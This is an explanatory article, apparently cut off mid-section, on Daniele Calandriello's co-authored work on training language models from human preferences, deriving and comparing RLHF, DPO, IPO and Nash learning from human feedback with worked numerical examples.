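# Daniele Calandriello's work on preference optimization: IPO, Nash learning and the case against RLHF and DPO

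## Calandriello's research and how human preferences train a language model

Daniele Calandriello is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of several papers on preference optimization, the training of language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. Two of the papers criticise standard methods. One introduces IPO and proves that an established method, direct preference optimization (DPO), can lose its safeguard against overfitting, in which a model copies the accidents of a limited dataset. The other introduces Nash learning from human feedback and argues mainly that one score per response cannot represent many of the preferences that groups of people hold. Both criticisms concern the step in training where developers turn comparisons between two responses into a score for each.

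### Career and authorship

Before working on language models, Calandriello studied kernel methods, which make predictions about a new example from its similarity to earlier ones. After a master's degree at the Politecnico di Milano, Calandriello did a doctorate on these methods at the Lille centre of Inria, France's national institute for computer science, under Michal Valko and Alessandro Lazaric. Kernel methods need a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, and the table grows with the square of their number. In the thesis, *Efficient Sequential Learning in Structured and Constrained Environments* (2017), Calandriello cut the running time from quadratic to nearly linear by reading the data once, in sequence, and keeping only a small "dictionary" of informative examples.

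Calandriello then took a postdoctoral position in Genoa. *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2020), from February 2020, lists Calandriello's address as the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia there. *Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items* (Calandriello, Dereziński and Valko, 2020), from June, lists DeepMind Paris, so the move falls in the first half of that year. For some time the subjects stayed close to the thesis: sampling, the optimisation of noisy functions, and exploration in reinforcement learning. The online bibliography *Daniele Calandriello*, which covers at least 47 papers from 2013 to 2025, has its first entry on human preferences in 2023. Papers on preferences make up most of the entries for 2024, and later work extends to multi-turn conversations, distillation and mathematics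 agents. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) still lists Calandriello's address as Google DeepMind. The paper later appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

Calandriello shares credit for all the arguments about preference training with co-authors. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), the IPO paper, has circulated since 2023 and lists Calandriello fifth of seven authors. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) has eighteen authors. Nine of them, including Calandriello, are marked as equal contributors, and Calandriello is one of four corresponding authors. Calandriello's leading role is clearest in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues,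 2024), which connects the other two papers. It names Calandriello and Daniel Guo as equal first authors and Calandriello as the only corresponding author.

Calandriello is not known to have set out a personal position on these questions in a talk, essay or interview, so the record consists of the joint papers. Valko, Calandriello's former supervisor and a co-author of all three papers, has spoken publicly about Nash learning. For example, in *Nash and Nemirovski walk into a bar*, a talk at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, Valko (2025) presented it as a more direct alternative to reward models.

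### One prompt, two responses

Preference training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Mathematically, the model is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y) to each possible response y to a prompt. The policy before preference training is the reference policy, πref.

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" Developers draw two responses from the sampling distribution, written μ. This is often the reference policy itself, though developers may also reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. One response is a single sentence giving seven minutes for a soft yolk, and the other is a paragraph with separate times for soft, medium and hard. A human rater reads both and picks one. People find this easier than writing a good answer from scratch, which is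 a large part of the method's appeal.

The record of that choice contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how strongly the rater felt or how many others would agree. Azar and colleagues define the true preference p(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a person drawn at random prefers y to y′. If 73 people in 100 would choose the short answer about eggs, that probability is 0.73. A dataset with one verdict on the pair records only which answer won, and 27 times in 100 that is the long answer.

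### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to make use of such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its first stage fits a reward model, which takes one response and gives it a score r(y). To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the short answer has a score of 2 and the long one a score of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Munos and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where each player has a single number and any two players' numbers can be used to estimate the result of a game between them.

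In practice the reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average, over all recorded pairs, of

−log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where y is the winner and y′ the loser. A pair with a score difference of 1 in the right direction adds a loss of 0.31, and the same difference in the wrong direction adds 1.31. If people's choices really do follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

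### Raising the score without straying

In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A policy with no other aim could drift a long way from the model that developers started with, so the objective includes a cost for distance:

J(π) = (average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − τ KL(π ‖ πref)

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of log(π(y)/πref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that are improbable under πref. A larger τ strengthens the penalty and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward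 model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since without it the policy might produce only a few high-scoring answers.

Because a response consists of discrete words, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective through the act of writing one. They use reinforcement learning instead, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is expensive and often unstable. Yet the policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula:

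π(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score.

Azar and colleagues give a short proof in an appendix. If πr is the policy in the formula, the objective can be rewritten as J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ πr). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the objective is largest at π = πr.

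Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers about eggs equal probability, and the short answer scores 1 higher. With τ = 1, the best policy favours the short answer by about 2.7 to 1. With τ = 10 the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, and with τ = 0.1 it is about 22,000 to 1.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues saw that one can solve the formula for the score instead of the policy. Taking logarithms gives

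r(y) = τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) + τ log Z

This looks useless at first, since Z is a sum over every possible text and nobody can compute it at reasonable cost. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

r(y) − r(y′) = τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) − τ log(π(y′)/πref(y′))

Everything on the right comes from the two language models. Substituting it into the loss for the reward model gives the DPO loss, again with y as the winner and y′ as the loser:

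−log σ( τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) − τ log(π(y′)/πref(y′)) )

Developers now average this loss over the recorded pairs and train the policy directly to minimise it (Rafailov and colleagues write β instead of τ). For each pair, they need the probabilities of both responses under the current policy and under the reference policy. They do not need a separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate responses during training.

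The quantity τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) acts as an implicit score, positive for responses that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. At the start π equals πref, so all implicit scores are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each step pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, weighted by σ(loser's implicit score − winner's implicit score). This weight is one half at the start, close to 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong, and small for a pair it ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model's text could degenerate.

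Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality. Under mild conditions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model differs from some implicit score only by a constant for each prompt. Azar and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy even when people's real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some set of finite scores minimises the reward loss. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These experiments measured performance on particular tasks and did not test whether the assumptions that the two methods share are sound.

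### The two approximations

Azar and colleagues begin the IPO paper with two approximations that RLHF depends on. One is that scores for single responses can stand in for comparisons between them. With only two responses, this works for any preference rate short of unanimity, because some difference in scores will reproduce it. With three, it restricts which preferences the scores can represent. Suppose 73% of people prefer a short answer about eggs to a long one, and 73% prefer the long one to a third that adds a history of the egg timer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these preferences corresponds to a score difference of about 1, so the short answer must score about 2 higher than the third, which implies that 88% of people prefer it. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

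The other approximation is that a reward model stays accurate on responses unlike those in its training data. Raters compared responses from the sampling distribution, but reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that distribution and towards whatever scores highest, including text that scores highly by mistake. Suppose the raters saw answers of one to five sentences and tended to choose the more detailed ones. A reward model fitted to those choices might give its top score to an answer of fifty sentences, although no rater saw an answer that long. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards such answers, but it does not correct their scores.

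DPO has no reward model, so it avoids the problem of how accurate one is on new text. This helps only partly, because the policy itself still has to generalise from a fixed set of responses. Calandriello and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on online training that a policy can reach a low loss on such a dataset and still favour bad responses outside it, where there are no comparisons to penalise them.

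DPO keeps the assumption about scores. Azar and colleagues write that DPO "still heavily relies" on it, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of preference-training methods, makes the same point. Under DPO, each response has a single score, τ log(π(y)/πref(y)), and the loss is based on the assumption that only the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other.

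## Proofs about fixed datasets: why DPO can overfit and what IPO changes

Azar and colleagues treat RLHF, DPO and IPO as versions of one objective, ΨPO, named after the Greek letter psi. Here Ψ can be any function that never decreases as a preference probability rises. The policy should maximise

(average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y drawn from π and y′ drawn from μ) − τ KL(π ‖ πref)

The response y comes from the policy, the response y′ it is compared with comes from the sampling distribution, and Ψ converts the probability that y is preferred into a score. The KL penalty is the same as in RLHF.

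### Why unanimous labels defeat the KL penalty

RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of winning, when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds that y beats y′ equal the difference in their rewards, r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The objective therefore has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

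Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, although this changes the result of fewer than one comparison in a hundred. If everyone prefers y to y′, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the score gap between the two responses in the Bradley–Terry model. The best policy weights each response by exp(r(y)/τ). Dividing an infinite gap by τ leaves it infinite, so the policy gives y′ a probability of zero, however large τ is.

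The DPO loss shows the same thing from another side. Write

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/πref(y)) − log(π(y′)/πref(y′))

for the log-ratio gap, which measures how far training has moved the policy towards y and away from y′. When y always wins, the loss on the pair is −log σ(τh). This keeps falling as h grows, so it has no minimum at any finite h. The value of τ affects how large h must be for the loss to reach a given level, but it does not make h stop.

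Small sets of labels are often unanimous even though few real preferences are. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent raters will all choose it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, and a single rater's label is always unanimous. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note that most preference datasets either have one rater per pair or release only the aggregated choice. They warn against confusing one recorded vote with universal agreement, but DPO's exact optimum on such data is the same in both cases.

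RLHF should fail too by the same formula, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because its reward model is underfitted. Infinite scores would fit unanimous labels best, but a real, regularised reward model never reaches them, so the second stage of RLHF works with finite scores that a KL penalty can balance. DPO has no reward model and so lacks this protection. The proof that RLHF and DPO share an optimum does not cover this case, because no finite scores minimise the reward loss on unanimous labels. The underfitting explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally. Azar and colleagues also grant that early stopping can restrain DPO.

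### Deriving the IPO loss

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The objective becomes the policy's average win rate minus the KL penalty. If w(y) is the average win rate of y against the sampling distribution, the best policy is

π(y) = πref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio of two responses' probabilities cannot move from its reference value by more than a factor of e^(1/τ). With τ = 1 that is a factor of 2.7.

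Developers could pursue this objective by reinforcement learning, with w(y) as the reward, but they would first have to estimate w(y). Azar and colleagues avoid this step much as DPO avoids the reward model. Under the best policy every pair satisfies

h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ

so one could train the policy by penalising the squared difference between the two sides. A dataset contains verdicts on pairs, however, and no win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that the verdicts are enough. Replace w(y) − w(y′) by 1 if the rater chose y and by 0 if the rater chose y′, and the average loss changes only by a constant. For any individual pair the replacement is wrong. It works on average because h is one term for y minus another for y′, and the verdicts on y against randomly drawn opponents average out to w(y). The argument requires that both responses come independently from the same distribution.

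Each record then enters the loss twice, once in each order. The average of the two terms is ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²], and completing the square gives, apart from a constant,

(h(y, y′) − 1/(2τ))²

with y as the winner and y′ as the loser. This is the IPO loss. It reaches its minimum at h = 1/(2τ) and rises again beyond that point. *C2-DPO* (2025) gives an equivalent description: IPO trains a classifier whose labels are 0.62 for the winner and 0.38 for the loser, where ordinary classification would use 1 and 0.

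Raters who disagree pull h in opposite directions. Suppose there are only two responses, equally probable under both the reference policy and the sampling distribution. If 80% of people choose y, IPO's optimum is h = 0.3/τ and DPO's is log(0.8/0.2)/τ, or about 1.39/τ. If everyone chooses y, IPO's optimum rises to 0.5/τ and DPO's becomes infinite. The table gives the resulting probability of y. Azar and colleagues work out the unanimous case, in which IPO gives π(y) = σ(0.5/τ).

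| τ | DPO, 80% prefer y | DPO, all prefer y | IPO, 80% prefer y | IPO, all prefer y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, but all three labels collected for the pair favor it, then at τ = 1 the probability DPO gives that response rises from 0.80 to 1, while IPO's rises only from 0.57 to 0.62. IPO is more stable, but at the same τ it also responds less to a real majority.

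### Simulations with three responses and with a thousand

Azar and colleagues then trained very small policies to see whether gradient descent behaves as the formulas predict. One simulation had three responses and three recorded preferences: ya over yb, yb over yc, and ya over yc. The policy had one adjustable number for each response. They trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. DPO put all the probability on ya at every value of τ, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when τ was large.

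IPO cannot hit its target on all three of these pairs, because the gap between ya and yc has to equal the sum of the other two gaps. At τ = 1 the target is 0.5 for each pair. The best compromise is gaps of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

A larger simulation used 1,000 equally preferred responses, so every true preference was 0.5 and the right policy was uniform. Each response appeared in about two of the 1,000 random comparisons, and by chance some only won and others only lost. DPO concentrated on a few of the winners even when τ was large, and at low τ it gave some of the losers a probability of about e^(−57). IPO came close to the uniform policy as τ increased, but it also failed at low τ. With 100 responses, both methods approached the right policy as the number of comparisons grew from 100 to 1,000, and IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons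 as DPO.

These simulations confirm the mechanism, but those with indifferent preferences favour IPO by design. Their reference policy is already the right answer, so the method that stays closer to it does better. They do not test which method learns more from informative labels.

### What a Bradley–Terry fit preserves

In another example from the paper, IPO and DPO seem to choose different responses. The example has four responses and a uniform reference policy. People prefer y4 to each of the others 75% of the time, y1 to y2 99% of the time, y2 to y3 75% of the time and y3 to y1 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4 and DPO picks y1, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference.

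A theorem in the appendix of the Nash paper, which all seven authors of the IPO paper also signed, conflicts with this report. Munos and colleagues consider the scores r that best fit a set of preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, given unlimited data. For each response, take the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over opponents from the sampling distribution. This is the win rate that the fitted model predicts, and they prove that it equals the true average win rate, whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof rests on one derivative. Changing r(y) slightly changes the fit in proportion to

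μ(y) × (true average win rate of y − fitted average win rate of y)

and at the best fit this must be zero. The model may be wrong about individual pairs, but for each response the errors cancel.

The fitted win rate rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate always has a higher score. The same holds for DPO, whose implicit scores minimise the same loss. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for DPO directly. With uniform sampling, the average win rates in the example are 0.4975 for y1, 0.3775 for y2, 0.4375 for y3 and 0.6875 for y4, so DPO's exact optimum favours y4, as IPO's does. Even the log-odds objective favours y4, with an average of 0.82 against 0.60 for y1. The reported choice of y1 does not match the exact optimum under uniform sampling.

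With a uniform reference policy and unlimited data, DPO and IPO both rank responses by average win rate, but their optimal policies differ in how far they move from the reference policy. At τ = 0.1, DPO's exact optimum makes y4 about 5,000 times as probable as y1, while IPO's makes it about 7 times as probable.

### One family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), by Tang, Guo and colleagues including Calandriello, attributes this disagreement to the shape of the loss. They observe that predicting the winner of a comparison is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have long had many loss functions. Applying any of these to βh, where β sets the strength of regularisation, gives a method of preference training. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−βh)). IPO uses the squared loss, (βh − 1)², with β equal to 2τ. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses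 the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh). Other classification losses, such as the exponential loss, give methods that nobody had tried.

The losses differ most when h is large. The logistic loss keeps decreasing, so training continues to increase h, though more and more weakly. The hinge loss becomes flat once βh reaches 1, so training on that pair stops. The squared loss rises again after its minimum, so training reduces h if it goes past that point. In this account, DPO fails on unanimous labels because its loss has a slowly decaying tail, and other losses with such tails fail in the same way.

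Near the reference policy, where h is small, the smooth losses all resemble the squared loss. One term of the approximation favours winners over losers, another penalises h², and their relative size shows how strongly each method regularises. With τ defined as in the IPO paper, DPO acts near the reference policy like IPO with a τ one quarter as large. Much of the contrast in the four-response example therefore comes from this difference in scale. At τ = 0.025, IPO would make y4 about 2,000 times as probable as y1, much closer to DPO's 5,000. When labels are unanimous, rescaling τ does not remove the difference between the methods.

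Tang and colleagues accept that the logistic loss is "reasonably well behaved" in practice, because real preferences are almost never deterministic. This is consistent with their summarisation experiments, where the losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL distances from the starting policy, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The squared loss did best with β at about 1, and most of the others with β at about 10. So a developer who tunes β for each loss may see little difference between them.

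The paper also identifies a weakness that IPO shares with DPO. Both penalise h² on responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses the current policy generates. When Tang and colleagues trained language models with the squared loss, the two penalties tracked each other near the reference policy, but less closely as the policy moved away from it.

### Ratios without probabilities, and margins that are too small

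The IPO loss depends on the winner's and loser's probabilities only through their ratio. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them a probability of 0.2. With τ = 1, a policy that gives the winner 0.02 and the loser 0.012 has an IPO loss of almost zero, although both have become much less likely and 97% of the probability is now on responses that nobody compared. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO permits the same outcome. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses this effect, known as likelihood displacement, for a general loss that covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

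Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum if the sampling distribution covers every response the reference policy can produce. Their appendix shows that when the data omit one of three responses, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. For language models, whose possible responses are practically unlimited, no finite dataset comes close to full coverage. *Cal-DPO* (2024) describes one remedy, a calibration term that controls the implicit scores themselves and that developers can combine with IPO.

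Another objection is that IPO's target can be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), if a loss has a finite target B for the log-ratio gap, the trained policy's ratio of winner to loser probability is e^B times the reference policy's ratio. For IPO, B is 1/(2τ). Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 10 times as probable as the winner. At τ = 1, IPO multiplies the winner's relative probability by 1.65, so the loser is still 6 times as probable. IPO reverses the ranking only if τ is below 0.22. Long texts can differ in probability by far larger factors, and for a factor of e^50, τ must be below 0.01.

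Any method that stays near a reference policy, including IPO, inherits some of that policy's mistakes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for RLHF and DPO under the Bradley–Terry model. With an 80% preference and τ = 1, the multiplier is 4, so in the same example the loser would still be 2.5 times as probable. Unlike IPO's multiplier, however, DPO's grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for applying the same target to easy pairs, where the winner is much better, and to hard ones. If many raters judge each pair, averaging their judgments produces different gaps for different pairs, as in the 80% case above. With one label per pair, only similarities between pairs can produce different gaps.

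Experiments by Chen, Malladi and colleagues also complicate the overfitting argument. At DPO's exact optimum on unanimous labels, every recorded winner would be more probable than its loser, but in the experiments DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking, even on training data. On one validation set, Zephyr 7B, an open model trained with DPO, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs. Perfect optimisation on the true preference rates would have given 99% at the median setting of τ. Trained models can evidently stop far short of the optimum the proof describes. They may still overfit before reaching it, but the proof does not show how much.

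### What comparisons can reveal

More recent theory examines what these methods learn when data are plentiful but the Bradley–Terry model is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), show that a Bradley–Terry fit finds the member of its family closest, in KL divergence, to the preferences that the data encode. Wills and colleagues measure how large the remaining error must be. They add up the log-odds of the preferences around a triangle of three responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model the sum is always zero. For the three answers about eggs, whose preferences of 73%, 73% and 60% no set of scores could fit, it is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. The average square of this sum, which they call triangle-curl, gives a lower bound on DPO's loss that holds however large the model is. The theorem requires preferences bounded away from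 0 and 1, so it does not cover the unanimous case on which the IPO paper concentrates.

More data does not remove the influence of the sampling distribution either. Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains an example in which DPO ranks y2 above y1 when a third response makes up 2% of the samples, but reverses the order at 4%. A response's average win rate, known in voting theory as the normalised Borda score, depends on which responses it is compared with. It is also hard to estimate for rare responses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove an error bound that grows as the least-sampled response becomes rarer.

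IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it maximises the same win rate and so also depends on the sampling distribution. Suppose 51% of people prefer y1 to y2, 51% prefer y1 to y3, and 99% prefer y2 to y3. A majority prefers y1 to each alternative, which makes it a Condorcet winner. With uniform sampling, however, its average win rate is 0.51 and that of y2 is 0.66, so IPO ranks y2 first. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for all possible preferences. IPO keeps the right order when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that for any three ranked responses, people prefer the first to the third at least as often as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. For any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that response first. Finding it requires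 knowing something about the preferences beforehand, though sampling more often from responses that people already tend to prefer brings the distribution closer to one that works.

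## Proofs about competing policies: Nash learning from human feedback

IPO compares every response against one fixed opponent, the sampling distribution, so the policy it produces can change when that distribution does. Munos and colleagues let the opponent vary and look for a policy that no other policy can beat. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and gives the probability that a person prefers the first. Developers can start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, then train it as a classifier on human judgments.

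### Three complaints about reward models

One complaint is that scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues imagine three people who each rank three responses consistently. From best to worst, one ranks them y3, y1, y2, another y2, y3, y1, and the last y1, y2, y3. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. Any scores that put y1 above y2 and y2 above y3 must also put y1 above y3, which contradicts the majority's preference.

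If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal scores and so predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss on a pair is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a preference model that has learned the true rate of 2/3. The log-odds around this cycle add up to 2.08 instead of zero by the triangle measure of Wills and colleagues. This constructed example proves that cycles can arise among consistent people, but Munos and colleagues do not measure how often cycles occur in real preference data.

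Reward models also depend on which responses raters compared. In the same cycle, suppose y2 makes up half of the samples and the other two a quarter each. The average win rates become 0.54 for y1, 0.50 for y2 and 0.46 for y3, so y1 gets the highest fitted score. If y3 were sampled more often instead, y2 would score highest, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on the sampling distribution whenever the Bradley–Terry model does not hold exactly, the same condition as for DPO. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a preference model learns the true rate for each pair however often the pair appears. With limited data, it too is less accurate on rare pairs, as the paper acknowledges.

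The remaining complaint is that maximising a score can select a single answer when people disagree. Comparing this with the alternative requires the game that Munos and colleagues define.

### The preference game

p(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. In a two-player game, one player chooses π to maximize this probability and the other chooses π′ to minimize it. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and no other policy is preferred to that one more than half the time. In the three-person cycle, a policy that always answers y1 loses to y3 two times in three, but a policy that gives each response with probability 1/3 ties with every opponent.

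The KL-regularised version charges both players for leaving the reference policy. The first player's payoff is

p(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ πref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ πref)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y) = πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

where p(y ≻ π) is the win rate of y against the policy itself. This is IPO's formula with the policy in place of the sampling distribution, and the same limit of e^(1/τ) on changes in probability ratios applies. But π now appears on both sides, so the formula describes the equilibrium without giving a direct way to compute it.

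Maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can lead to different policies under such constraints, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In an example from the paper's appendix, responses y1, y2 and y3 have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must make y1 twice as probable as y2. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from giving y1 two-thirds of the time and y2 one-third. Always answering y3 scores only 0.69, yet people prefer it to that mixture 50 times in 99, because y2's large score raises the mixture's average more than its chance of winning.

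### A divided population

To support the complaint about divided opinion, Munos and colleagues use a population of three types. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type chooses at random on the other pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 each make up 1/3 + ε/2.

At ε = 0.04, 64.7% of people prefer y2 to y1, 67.7% prefer y1 to y3, and 67.7% prefer y3 to y2. At the equilibrium without a penalty, every response must win exactly half the time. For y1, this means that its losses to y2 cancel its wins over y3:

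0.147 π(y2) = 0.177 π(y3)

The matching condition for y2 makes π(y1) equal to π(y2), and the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 are about 0.353, 0.353 and 0.293. Maximising reward alone always selects y1, because its average win rate is 0.51, compared with 0.49 for y2 and 0.50 for y3.

However, RLHF normally has a KL penalty, which makes its policy mixed too. The table assumes a uniform sampling distribution and a uniform reference policy.

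| Method | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF, τ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| RLHF, τ = 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Nash equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The equilibrium differs sharply from the result of unpenalised reward maximisation. It differs less from RLHF at τ = 0.1, and much of that difference comes from the same fourfold difference in scale as between DPO and IPO. RLHF with τ = 0.4 comes close to the penalised equilibrium.

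Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of preferences and changes smoothly with the mix of types, while the reward maximiser jumps from y1 to y2 as ε passes through zero. Both points hold in this example, but neither holds in general. Even here the probabilities do not match the group sizes. Type 1 is the smallest group and its one firm preference favours y2, yet y3 is the least probable response. With only two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium also jumps, from always giving y1 when 51% of people prefer it to always giving y2 when 49% prefer y1. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, a 51% majority gives y1 a probability of 0.525, so in this case the smoothness comes from the penalty.

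### Nash-MD and its guarantee

The algorithm for finding the penalised equilibrium is Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a method that takes limited steps in the space of probability distributions. With step size η, each step has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy geometrically: π̃(y) is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) πref(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, p(y ≻ π̃).
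3. Make the new policy proportional to π̃(y) exp(η p(y ≻ π̃)).

Mixing pulls the policy towards the reference, and the exponential term raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture. Standard mirror descent has the same pull, but it measures win rates against the current policy. In a cyclic game, a policy trained against itself may circle the equilibrium, so that only the average of all its past versions converges. Storing many past versions of a language model takes a lot of space, but Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD's latest policy converges without averaging.

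If π* is the penalised equilibrium, each step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ new policy) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ old policy) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ comes from the mixing, and 2η² is the cost of taking a finite step. The rest of the proof uses the definition of equilibrium: after penalties, π* wins at least half the time against the mixture, so the remaining term cannot increase the distance. With η = 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t, the bound after T steps is

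KL(π* ‖ πT) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1))

For τ = 0.1 this is 800/(T+1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps, compared with about 800 for τ = 1. At that divergence, the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most about 7 percentage points. The bound gives no information early in training. For τ = 0.1, the equilibrium's divergence from the reference policy is at most 1/(2τ) = 5, because a larger penalty would outweigh even a 100% win rate, and the bound falls below 5 only after about 160 steps.

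The theorem assumes exact preference probabilities and a table with a separate entry for every response, neither of which is available with a language model. In practice, training samples one response from the policy and another from the mixture. A gradient step then raises or lowers the probability of the policy's response, depending on the preference model's output and the KL penalty. The reference policy's weight in the mixture, α, stays fixed, whereas the corresponding weight in the theorem, ητ, shrinks.

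The implementation also changes the mixture, because normalising it over all possible texts is infeasible. It instead mixes the two models' next-token probabilities and normalises at each token. The normalising constant at each token depends on the words before it, so the distribution over whole responses differs from the one in the proof. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work.

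### Why online IPO plays the same game

Calandriello and colleagues found that IPO, originally derived without any game, leads to the same equilibrium once its data come from the current policy. In online IPO, the policy generates both responses, a preference model labels them, and training minimises the usual IPO loss without differentiating through the sampling.

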